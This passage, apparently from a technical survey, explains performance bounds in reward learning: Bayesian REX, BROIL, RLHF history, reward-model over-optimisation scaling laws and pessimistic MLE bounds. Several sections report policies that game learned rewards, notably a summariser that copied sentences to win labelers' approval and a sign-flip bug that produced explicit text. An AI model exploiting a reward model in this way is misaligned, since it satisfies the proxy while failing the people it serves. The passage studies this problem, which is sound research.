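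Differences in length explain only some of the errors. In one game of Space Invaders, a researcher hid behind a barrier without shooting. This game scored nothing but had a bound of 39.0, while a shorter game that scored 315 points had a bound of 25.9. Comparing only the first 600 steps of each game corrected the order. But in Beam Rider, over an equal 2,000 steps, a policy trained on the Bayesian REX reward had a bound of 38.1 and a score of 649, while a policy trained on the true score had a bound of 19.5 and a score of 2,135. Training had found behaviour that earned high reward under most of the sampled rewards, partly through mistakes they shared.

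Brown and colleagues also tried two common substitutes for a posterior. The first, an ensemble of five T-REX networks, gave the do-nothing policy the lowest bound in four games, including Breakout and Seaquest, but in Beam Rider it gave policy D a lower bound than A, B and C. The second, dropout, switches off random parts of one network to produce a spread of predictions. It gave the do-nothing policy by far the highest bound in Breakout and Seaquest.

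### Whether the bound holds 95% of the time

These experiments test whether the bounds rank policies correctly, which is an easier test than whether they hold 95% of the time. The sampled weights always have length 1, but game scores have their own scale, so a bound of 31.5 can't be compared with a score of 2,587. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, a workshop paper on an earlier version of the method, Brown and Niekum (2019) said that the results are most useful for comparing policies because the scale of the true reward is unknown.

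The researchers could have tested the bounds directly on the grids, since they knew the true weights and could have rescaled them. But the paper and its appendix report only policy loss for the grids, not how often a bound held.

The do-nothing policies provide a partial check because they score zero, and zero stays zero however the reward is scaled. If the true reward is the game's score, a valid lower bound for these policies cannot be positive. It was positive in three of the five games: 1.0 in Breakout, 3.8 in Space Invaders and 842.5 in Seaquest. If each bound independently had a 5% chance of failing, three or more of the five would fail about once in 900 tries. If learned rewards have no fixed zero point and only comparisons between policies matter, these positive bounds may not be errors, but then the method does not solve the problem Brown and colleagues state, which is to bound the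 return itself.

Later evidence is more favourable but comes from an easier setting. Trinh and colleagues found that a 2018-style bound exceeded the true loss in almost all of the 5-by-5 grids they tested. They used optimal demonstrations and four known features, so the test does not cover comparisons or features that a network has learned.

Brown and colleagues write that their bounds are "only safe with respect to the assumptions that we make". The assumptions they list are good features, accurate preferences and a Markov chain that explores the posterior quickly. The bounds also depend on the prior.

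The features matter most, because no choice of weights can represent something the frozen network leaves out. If a game penalised the player for hitting a friendly ship and the 64 features did not encode friendly ships, every sampled reward would omit the penalty, and the posterior could be narrow but wrong. Brown and colleagues left detecting missing features to future work. The workshop version trained its features only on the ranking, and in Enduro it gave a policy scoring 149 a higher bound (−127.9) than policies scoring 450 (−156.0) and 570 (−176.5). Brown and Niekum suspected that the features had overfitted the ranking, which is why the later version added the other training tasks.

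The preference model uses a fixed rate of human error for a given gap in return, which Brown and colleagues did not fit to data. It also treats the 66 pairs from one ranking of 12 demonstrations as independent judgements, which tends to make the posterior too narrow because pairs from the same ranking are not independent.

The prior excludes weights that give the worst demonstration a negative return. Brown and colleagues explain that this only shifts the range of returns and doesn't affect the fit to the ranking. But as in Knox and colleagues' grid, such a shift can change which policy is best when policies last for different numbers of steps. Here, one lasts 1,400 steps and another 100,000.

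The bound does not account for error from the sampler. In 2018 Brown and Niekum had added a margin for the finite number of samples, but Bayesian REX reports the plain quantile. Brown and colleagues kept 9,750 samples, so the margin would be small if those samples were independent. But each proposal changes a weight by only about 0.005, so neighbouring samples are very similar. If the chain accepted every proposal and the data did not confine it, its 200,000 steps would be equivalent to only about 80 independent samples. The plain 5% quantile of 80 returns is the fourth lowest, whereas a 95% confidence bound on that quantile would have to use the lowest. A real posterior confines the chain to a smaller region, which takes less time to explore, so the equivalent number of independent samples could be higher. The published evidence on this consists of plots from the workshop paper for three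 of its 65 weights.

### Training a policy to be safe under many rewards

Users can identify a risky policy after training with Bayesian REX's performance bound, but the training itself does not ensure that the policy meets the bound. For example, the Breakout policy with a quantile of −370 was trained on the method's own most probable reward. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) includes the risk of poor performance in the training objective. Its method, BROIL, works with any distribution over rewards, whether from demonstrations, comparisons or a prior.

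They did not optimise the value at risk for two reasons. Finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The value at risk also ignores how bad the worst cases are. Two policies can both have a 5% quantile of 1, even if one earns 0 in the worst 5% of cases and the other earns −1,000.

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return in those worst cases. With α = 0.95, it averages over the worst 5% of the posterior. It can never exceed the value at risk, so raising it also raises a floor under the quantile. BROIL maximises

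λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × CVaR

where the user chooses λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the policy is the best one for the average reward, as Ramachandran and Amir recommended. At λ = 0 only the worst cases count.

In the earlier example, the parcel robot gives a 90% chance to a wet-tile penalty of 0.5 and a 10% chance to a penalty of 5. The dry route returns 5 either way. The wet route returns 6 or −3, so its average is 5.1 and its CVaR at α = 0.95 is −3. The objective is 5 for the dry route and 8.1λ − 3 for the wet one. Because the wet route's average is only 0.1 higher, the robot takes it only if λ is above 0.988, which leaves a weight of less than 0.012 on CVaR.

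For a task with a finite number of states and known dynamics, BROIL finds the best policy by linear programming. The calculation rests on another formula for CVaR:

CVaR = max over σ of [ σ − (1/(1−α)) × average of max(0, σ − return) ]

For the wet route, σ = −3 gives −3, while σ = 6 gives 6 − 20 × 0.9 = −12, so the maximum is −3, as before. The program's main unknowns are u(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The return under each sampled reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. The other unknowns are σ and one shortfall per sampled reward, which must be at least zero and at least σ minus the return under that reward. The discounted visits to each state must also equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. The objective and constraints are all linear. Dividing u(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability that the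 policy takes action a there. Solving the program for a grid of 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop.

Brown and colleagues illustrated the method with an ageing machine, where replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost and doing nothing is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. With 2,000 sampled rewards and α = 0.99, the policy for λ = 1 never replaced parts. The policy for λ = 0 always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes, at random, in the two states before it. Choosing at random can be safest when each action does badly under different rewards, because it limits the loss under all of them.

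A second experiment used one demonstration that avoided red cells without showing how bad they were. BROIL had a higher average return and CVaR than both maximum-entropy IRL and a worst-case method derived from Syed and Schapire's game. But the researchers measured both quantities on the posterior that BROIL had optimised, which the other methods never used. So the comparison shows that the optimisation works, but it doesn't test whether the posterior is right.

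The policy's behaviour also depended on how the worst case was defined. When the policy maximised its own return, it took a shortcut through one red cell at λ = 0, because white cells might also be penalised and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. It avoided red cells when it maximised its advantage over the demonstrator, because any reward function that gives red cells a very low reward counts heavily against a policy that enters them if the demonstrator never did.

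The CVaR that BROIL reports is a weaker guarantee than it appears. With 2,000 samples and α = 0.99, it depends on the 20 worst rewards, and the program has chosen the policy to do well on those same 20. A fresh set of samples would give a fairer estimate. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL "does not guarantee safety".

### A policy-gradient version

A linear program needs a list of states and a model of how actions change them. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removed both requirements. Its algorithm runs the current policy, scores the same trajectories under each sampled reward, and finds the rewards under which the policy does worst. It then adjusts the policy to make good actions more likely, giving extra weight to those worst rewards. Each of them has weight λ + (1−λ)/(1−α), while every other reward has weight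 λ. With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.95, the weights are 4.8 and 0.8, so the worst rewards each count six times as much as the others. Scoring trajectories under many rewards needs no more interaction with the environment.

Javed and colleagues specified simple features by hand and used Bayesian REX to infer the posterior from a few comparisons. In one task, a robot had to collect trash without entering a grey border. In another, a robotic arm had to reach a target without crossing a region that no demonstration had entered.

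| Measure | Maximum likelihood reward | Average reward from Bayesian REX | Policy-gradient BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of trash collected | 2.6 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Steps in the grey border | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Arm: steps at the target | 16.8 | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Arm: steps in the unknown region | 28.4 | 13.5 | 1.7 |

In the trash task, the three comparisons left it unclear whether the demonstrator valued collecting trash or just staying in the white area. The average reward gave both about equal weight, so a policy could score well without collecting much trash. Some sampled rewards penalized being in the white area, and a policy could score well under those only by collecting trash. Guarding against poor performance under these rewards therefore made the robot both safer and better at collecting trash.

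The arm's posterior over the reward in the unknown region ranged from −1 to +1, as expected without data. Its average happened to be positive, so the policy trained on the average reward often entered the region. BROIL avoided the region and reached the target about as well as that policy did. In the Atari game Boxing, BROIL landed on average 23.9 more hits than it took, while the best of the five other methods averaged 1.7 more.

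These are large improvements, but Javed and colleagues reported the λ that worked best for the trash task and for Boxing. The values for the three tasks were 0.8, 0.15 and 0.3, so there is no obvious default. Someone who doesn't know the true reward can't pick λ by checking which policy collects the most trash. Training also sometimes became unstable near λ = 0. In a navigation task, the policy for λ = 0 had both a lower average return and a lower CVaR than the one for λ = 0.2, which couldn't happen if the optimisation had worked correctly.

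Javed and colleagues also represented the posterior with only 20 sampled rewards, so at α = 0.95 the worst 5% is a single reward. Even for a policy fixed in advance, the worst of 20 random draws has a 36% chance of lying above the true 5% quantile. Twenty samples can be enough for the method to produce more cautious behaviour, but they are too few to support a 95% bound.

Javed and colleagues got similar results when they replaced CVaR with the entropic risk measure, which gives bad outcomes exponentially more weight. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a pessimistic reward of the same form for language models. If the posterior for a response's reward is Gaussian with mean m and variance v, training should use

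m − v/(2τ)

where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. With τ = 0.5, a response with mean 2 and variance 1 is worth 1, while one with mean 1.5 and variance 0.04 is worth 1.46, so training favours the less uncertain response. A weaker KL penalty makes the deduction larger, and the developer does not have to tune the two separately. The formula needs a trustworthy variance for every response, including unusual responses that the policy discovers during training. It also gives no probability that the finished policy performs well.

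## 2017 to 2022: reward models trained on human comparisons and their over-optimisation

T-REX and Bayesian REX start from a fixed ranking of demonstrations. RLHF grew out of a setup in which a person compares samples of the learner's own behaviour and the learner uses her answers to improve. She only has to recognise good behaviour, so she can teach things she could not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot.

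### Comparisons before deep networks

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, had a robot try out a policy and an expert rank it against earlier ones. The algorithm estimated each policy's return as w·μ, where μ lists the share of time the robot spends in each of its sensor and motor states. It then searched for a new policy that had a high estimated return and also differed from those the expert had seen, and the cycle began again. To find w, it minimised

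½‖w‖² + C × Σξ

subject to w·(μ_B − μ_A) ≥ 1 − ξ for every pair in which the expert preferred B. Each pair has its own ξ ≥ 0, which measures how far w falls short of separating the two policies, and C sets the cost of falling short. Akrour and colleagues aimed to need only a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings. They proved convergence on an artificial problem called RiverSwim, but not for robots in general.

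Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, showed an expert pairs of short runs from the same starting state and used the expert's choices to update a probability distribution over the policy the expert wanted. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so they also selected pairs they expected to be informative. In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues applied this approach to reward functions, choosing comparisons for which either answer would rule out many of the remaining candidate reward weights. Both methods used models that were linear in their features, which kept the calculations manageable but limited the tasks they could handle.

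### Learning the reward and the policy together

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the linear models with neural networks. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. She picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers that she can't tell.
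3. The reward networks train on her answers, leaving out the pairs she couldn't judge.

Christiano and colleagues followed the basic approach of *APRIL* (2012), a method by Akrour and colleagues in which people compared whole trajectories. Using short clips instead, they needed about a hundred times as many comparisons but less than ten times as much human time.

They added up the predicted rewards in each clip and applied the Bradley–Terry formula, modified to assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. For the parcel robot, this lowers the predicted chance that a person prefers the dry route to staying at the door from 99.3% to 94.4%. The change matters most when someone presses the wrong key. In this example, one such mistake adds 5.0 to the training loss under the plain formula but only 2.9 under the modified one, so careless answers distort the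 reward less.

The predicted reward was the average of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the person's answers. To choose questions, the system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those for which the three networks' predictions differed most. For example, a pair was more likely to be shown to the person if the networks predicted chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the first clip would be preferred than if all three predicted 0.9. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing questions at random. They did not use the differences between predictions to estimate how badly the policy might perform.

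With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in simulated robot tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons for each. In Enduro, a driving game, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the resulting policy beat one trained on the game's own score with a comparable algorithm. In Q*bert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

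A one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from 900 human comparisons in under an hour. Nobody had a reward formula to score the backflip with, so the evidence that the training had worked was a video.

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly. The early comparisons had covered only clumsy play, and the learned reward captured only part of the true one. T-REX, which used a fixed ranking, later learned a reward that also favoured long games of Pong. If people keep comparing clips during training, they see the new behaviour and can rank it lower. This is a good practical remedy, but Christiano and colleagues did not prove how many further comparisons it takes to find every such error.

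### From clips to text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Labelers read four continuations of a text and picked the best. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. By the time of Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the recipe had three stages:

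1. Fine-tune a language model on responses written by people. The result is the starting policy.
2. Ask labelers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, split each ranking into pairs, and fit one reward model to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. Train the policy on this reward with a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization).

A ranking of K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, because each response appeared in up to eight pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. As with Bayesian REX, pairs from the same ranking are not independent, so counting each pair as a sample in a formula that assumes independence gives a bound that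 is too small.

In the third stage, training maximises

E[ r(x, y) − τ × log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + κ × E[ log π(z) ]

Here x is a prompt, π is the policy, y is the policy's response, and π₀ is the starting policy. The first term, r(x, y), is the learned reward.

The second term, the KL penalty, subtracts τ × ln 10, or 2.3τ, for a response that the policy has made ten times as likely as it was at the start. The average of this log ratio over the policy's responses is the KL divergence from the starting policy. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing to a single kind of response and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also needed it to keep the text coherent, because they had asked labelers to judge only its style. When they left out the penalty and trained GPT-2 to write positive text, it produced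 phrases such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily".

The last term rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text z from the original training data. Ouyang and colleagues added it because RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tests. Setting κ to zero gives the simpler objective that most theoretical work studies.

### Winning the comparison

All three teams judged the trained policies mainly by asking people to compare their responses with others.

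| Team | Trained policy | Compared with | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Positive continuations, 5,000 labels | GPT-2 before RLHF | 88% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Reddit summaries, 60,000 labels | Summaries written by people | 96% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Reddit summaries, 60,000 labels | First three sentences of the post | 45% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit summaries, 1.3 billion parameters | Summaries written by people | 61% |
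| Ouyang and colleagues | InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | GPT-3, same size | 85% |

The 96% was a warning sign, because Ziegler and colleagues found that the policy had become a "smart copier", which copied whole sentences from the Reddit posts 71% of the time. They had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a labeler in a hurry can check a copied sentence quickly. The researchers agreed with the labelers on the best of four options less than half the time. The policy had done well by the labelers' choices, but those choices did not match what the researchers wanted. Any guarantee that takes the labelers' preferences as the true reward would not have covered this problem.

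Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers more closely, and the labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs of summaries. Summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback were preferred to human-written ones in 61% of comparisons, versus 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Some of the gain came from longer summaries, since controlling for length lowered the feedback-trained models' win rates by about five percentage points.

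InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied its training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%. Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so there was little room for higher accuracy. But these figures cover only responses that people had compared, and the language model produces new ones during reinforcement learning.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

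Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise a policy against its reward model before the model's scores diverged from human judgments. They trained several policies with KL penalties of different strengths and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Policies that stayed fairly close to the initial policy improved. As the penalty weakened, the reward model predicted further gains but people liked the summaries less, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

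Repeating this experiment for many reward models would require a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its score, the "gold reward", as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

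They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is ln n − (n−1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 responses and 10 nats for 60,000. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.) Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

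best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early improvement and β the later decline. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 responses. The gain falls to zero at d = 4. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

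Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. That successful prediction is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they had already seen. They acknowledge that the reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so policies could be optimised against them further before the gold reward fell. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Making the policy larger had surprisingly little effect on over-optimisation. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence.

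Random error in the proxy cannot alone explain the decline in gold reward. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. The gold reward then rises, on average, half as much as the proxy and never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were better in every training comparison, the proxy may reward length without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers that are far too long.

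In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty gave a higher proxy reward at a given distance from the starting policy, but did not measurably improve the gold reward at that distance. Its effect on the gold reward was the same as stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Early stopping helps only if the developer knows when the gold reward peaks, and finding that peak requires the gold reward itself.

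Their set-up probably makes the problem look milder than it is with human labelers. The gold model and the proxies were all versions of GPT-3, so they may have shared some errors. The experiment also can't detect cases in which the gold model was wrong about what people wanted. Ziegler and colleagues' labelers made this kind of mistake when judging summaries.

### Later evidence on data and distance

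Methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also described these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model helps. If α and β stay the same from round to round, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that covering a distance d in k rounds instead of one adds βd × log k to the final gold reward. Going from one round to two then adds as much as going from eight to 16. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work that also found diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

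Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one and tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and one based on log M explained 99.0%, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The gains therefore grow very slowly with more comparisons, but the two best fits for this proxy are too close to identify the exact formula.

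The rule comes from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Aouad and colleagues proved that no policy can improve on the starting policy by more than

σ × √( 2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} )

on average, where K is the KL divergence and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. With p = 0.1 and no limit on K, raising M from 600 to 300,000 lifts this ceiling from 3.1σ to 4.7σ. The formula also suggests letting the KL divergence grow only as fast as log(pM), since going further brings no benefit that the data can support.

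This result puts a ceiling on how good the policy can be, so it isn't a performance guarantee, which would limit how bad the policy can be. Aouad and colleagues also proved that a policy can come close to the ceiling, but only for a particular set of comparisons, a particular starting policy and an ideal proxy. That proxy equals the average gold reward given the comparisons, so optimising it harder never lowers the expected gold reward. The theory explains why the gains level off, but not why they reverse. In the experiments, they used the gold reward to find the best n for each proxy, which a developer working with real people can't do.

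### How much a KL penalty protects

Suppose the parcel robot's starting policy takes the dry route 99% of the time and stays at the door 1% of the time. The learned weights are again (−10, −1, −1.5), which fit the owner's choices but penalise deliveries. Ziegler and colleagues give the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. The formula multiplies each option's starting probability by exp(learned return / τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

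| Penalty strength τ | Chance of staying at the door | KL divergence (nats) | Expected learned return | True policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 1% | 0 | −14.9 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.03 | −14.4 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 17% | 0.33 | −12.5 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.1 | −6.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 100% | 4.6 | 0.0 | 5.0 |

The robot ends up worse than it started at every value of τ, even though the learned return improves. A stronger penalty reduces the damage but does not show that the reward is wrong.

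If the true return always lies within a known range, a small KL divergence from the starting policy does limit how much the expected return can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the change is at most the width of that range times √(KL/2). At 0.03 nats, the robot's expected return can't fall by more than about 12% of the range. At 2 nats, the limit equals the whole range, so it rules nothing out. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies to a KL divergence of 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for positive text. At 6 nats, a policy could always give a kind of response that the starting model gave about once in 400 attempts. The inequality also limits only the change from the starting policy, so it bounds policy loss only if the starting policy's loss is known.

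A bug at OpenAI showed that a fine-tuned model can stay close to the original language model and still behave badly. Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training still favoured natural language. Labelers had been giving sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write it fluently in response to any prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

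Human evaluation can detect such failures, and its results can come with a confidence level. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3 percentage points. This result gives no limit on how bad the other 15% of responses are, or on how far the finished policy falls short of the best one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises developers not to rely on a high reward-model score, and to test the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

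None of the RLHF papers from 2017 to 2022 described here proves a bound on the true loss of the policy it trains. They fit a single reward function, or an average of three, and support their methods with average scores and human preferences. Safe RLHF's limit on harmful responses also relies on a learned model. Zhu and colleagues' 2023 bounds on policy loss apply to a different version of the method, which uses a linear reward and a deliberately pessimistic policy.

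## 2023: high-probability bounds for RLHF with a linear reward

Zhu and colleagues asked whether standard RLHF guarantees a bound on policy loss. They studied a simplified version in which the true reward is linear in known features (as in the IRL theorems of 2004 and 2007), people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and all comparisons come from a fixed dataset.

### The setting

In each comparison, a person sees a prompt s, drawn from a fixed distribution, and picks the better of two responses. A response a has d features φ(s, a), and its true reward is θ\*·φ(s, a). The feature vectors have length at most L. The true weights θ\* have length at most B and sum to zero, which fixes the constant that could otherwise be added to every reward when each response has its own separate reward. Reward training changes only the weights θ, not the features.

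The policy is greedy, meaning it answers each prompt with the response that has the highest learned reward. The analysis therefore leaves out the reinforcement-learning algorithm and the KL penalty. The probability in the bounds is over people's choices, with the true weights fixed.

The Bradley–Terry model also fixes the scale of the loss. If a policy's response to a prompt has a loss of 0.1, a person would choose the best response over it only 52.5% of the time, so 0.1 is a demanding target.

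### How well comparisons determine the weights

Lemma 3.1 in the paper limits the error of the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂. With probability at least 1−δ,

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖ ≤ C × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² )

where n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant that the paper does not specify. The left side is an unusual measure of distance. Write xᵢ for the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison i, and Σ for the average of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ. With λ = 0, the distance is

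√( average over i of ((θ̂ − θ\*)·xᵢ)² )

This is the typical error in the predicted reward gap across the pairs that people compared. Errors that don't affect those gaps don't contribute. A positive λ replaces Σ with Σ + λI, which makes every error contribute a little and makes the matrix invertible even when the data leave some directions untested.

The remaining symbol, γ, is the smallest slope of the logistic function that the assumptions allow. The slope measures how strongly choices respond to a change in the gap between two responses' rewards. At a gap of w, it is 1/(2 + eʷ + e⁻ʷ), which is 1/4 when the responses are equally good but only about 1/150 at a gap of 5, where people nearly always choose the better response.

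The proof compares this slope with the noise in the data. Wrong weights fit the choices worse, and γ is the minimum rate at which the fit worsens. Random choices can make wrong weights look better than they are, but a concentration inequality limits this effect to the order of √((d + log(1/δ))/n). Dividing this bound by γ gives the lemma.

The lemma generalises a result from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), which gave each item its own quality score and showed that the error depends on which pairs people compare. If we draw the items as points and join each pair that someone has compared, the lines may leave separate groups of points, and the data cannot relate the scores of one group to those of another. For the parcel robot, comparing only the dry and wet routes leaves staying at the door unconnected. Zhu and colleagues extended the analysis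 to arbitrary features, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) calls the resulting inequality a standard tool in RLHF theory.

### One misleading comparison

Theorem 3.9 shows that a greedy policy can perform badly even when the error is small in this sense. The example has one prompt and four responses. Of the n comparisons, n−1 are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3. No comparison includes response 4, which is the best. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is always zero, so its weight serves only to make the weights sum to zero.

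| Response | Features | True reward | Estimate if the person picks 3 over 2 | Estimate if the person picks 2 over 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | −1.36 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | −1.46 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The estimates are for large n. Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so the n−1 comparisons between them determine its weight accurately. The weight of the first feature depends entirely on the one comparison between responses 2 and 3. The person picks the worse of these two with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. When that happens, a higher first weight always makes the observed choice more probable, so maximum likelihood raises it until the weight vector reaches its maximum length, B = 2 here. The policy then picks response 1 and has a loss of 1.

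If the person picks response 3 instead, the policy chooses response 4 and has no loss. The expected loss therefore approaches 0.27 as n grows. Zhu and colleagues state only that it is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Their printed proof covers only n above 500, but the claim is also true for smaller n. After the wrong choice, the policy avoids responses 1 and 2 only if there are at least six comparisons between them and response 1 wins nearly all of these, which has a probability below 3%.

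This example is consistent with Lemma 3.1. The error in the first weight is about 2.4, but only one of the n comparisons tests that weight, so the error contributes about 2.4/√n to the distance. At n = 10,000, that is about 0.024. A greedy policy can still lose a great deal from this error because it picks the response with the highest estimated reward, which tends to be one whose reward is overestimated. Zhu and colleagues connect this failure to the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured.

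The example partly explains why guarantees were missing. At every n, the loss is at least 1 with a probability of more than 25%, so no bound below 1 can hold with 95% confidence for this policy. Plain maximum likelihood lacks such a guarantee here because none is possible.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

The alternative is to judge each policy by the least favourable weights that the data leave plausible. Zhu and colleagues call their algorithm pessimistic MLE. It has three steps:

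1. Form a confidence set of all permitted weight vectors θ whose distance from θ̂ is at most f, where f is the right side of Lemma 3.1.
2. For each policy, compute its average features μ over the prompts and subtract a reference vector v. The policy's pessimistic value is the lowest value of θ·(μ − v) over the confidence set.
3. Return the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

The second step has a simple formula:

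pessimistic value = θ̂·(μ − v) − f × √( (μ − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ − v) )

The first term is the estimated reward, measured from the reference. The second is a penalty that grows when the comparisons say little about the features in which the policy differs from the reference. (The formula ignores the limits on θ in the confidence set, which can only make the value more cautious.)

Suppose the person makes the wrong choice in the earlier example with four responses, with n = 10,000, f = 0.03, λ = 0 and v = 0. The second feature's direction has a penalty of 0.03 because almost every comparison tests it. The first feature's direction has a penalty of 0.03 × √10,000 = 3 because only one comparison in 10,000 tests it. The pessimistic values of responses 1 to 4 are then −1.54, −1.64, 0 and 0.07, so the policy picks response 4, as it also does if the person chooses correctly.

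Zhu and colleagues simulated this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. The error in the weights shrank as the lemma predicts. The greedy policy stayed bad, while the loss of the pessimistic policy fell towards zero. Zhu and colleagues do not state the value of f they used. It was probably much smaller than the theorem's f, which with C = 1 is so large that the pessimistic policy would prefer response 3 to response 4 until n reached about 50 million.

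### The guarantee and its proof

Theorem 3.2 states that, with probability at least 1−δ,

policy loss ≤ C × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ) × √( (μ\* − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ\* − v) )

where μ\* is the best policy's average feature vector. The final factor is the coverage term.

The proof splits the policy loss into three differences, with all values measured from the reference:

- the best policy's true value minus its pessimistic value
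- the best policy's pessimistic value minus the chosen policy's pessimistic value
- the chosen policy's pessimistic value minus its true value

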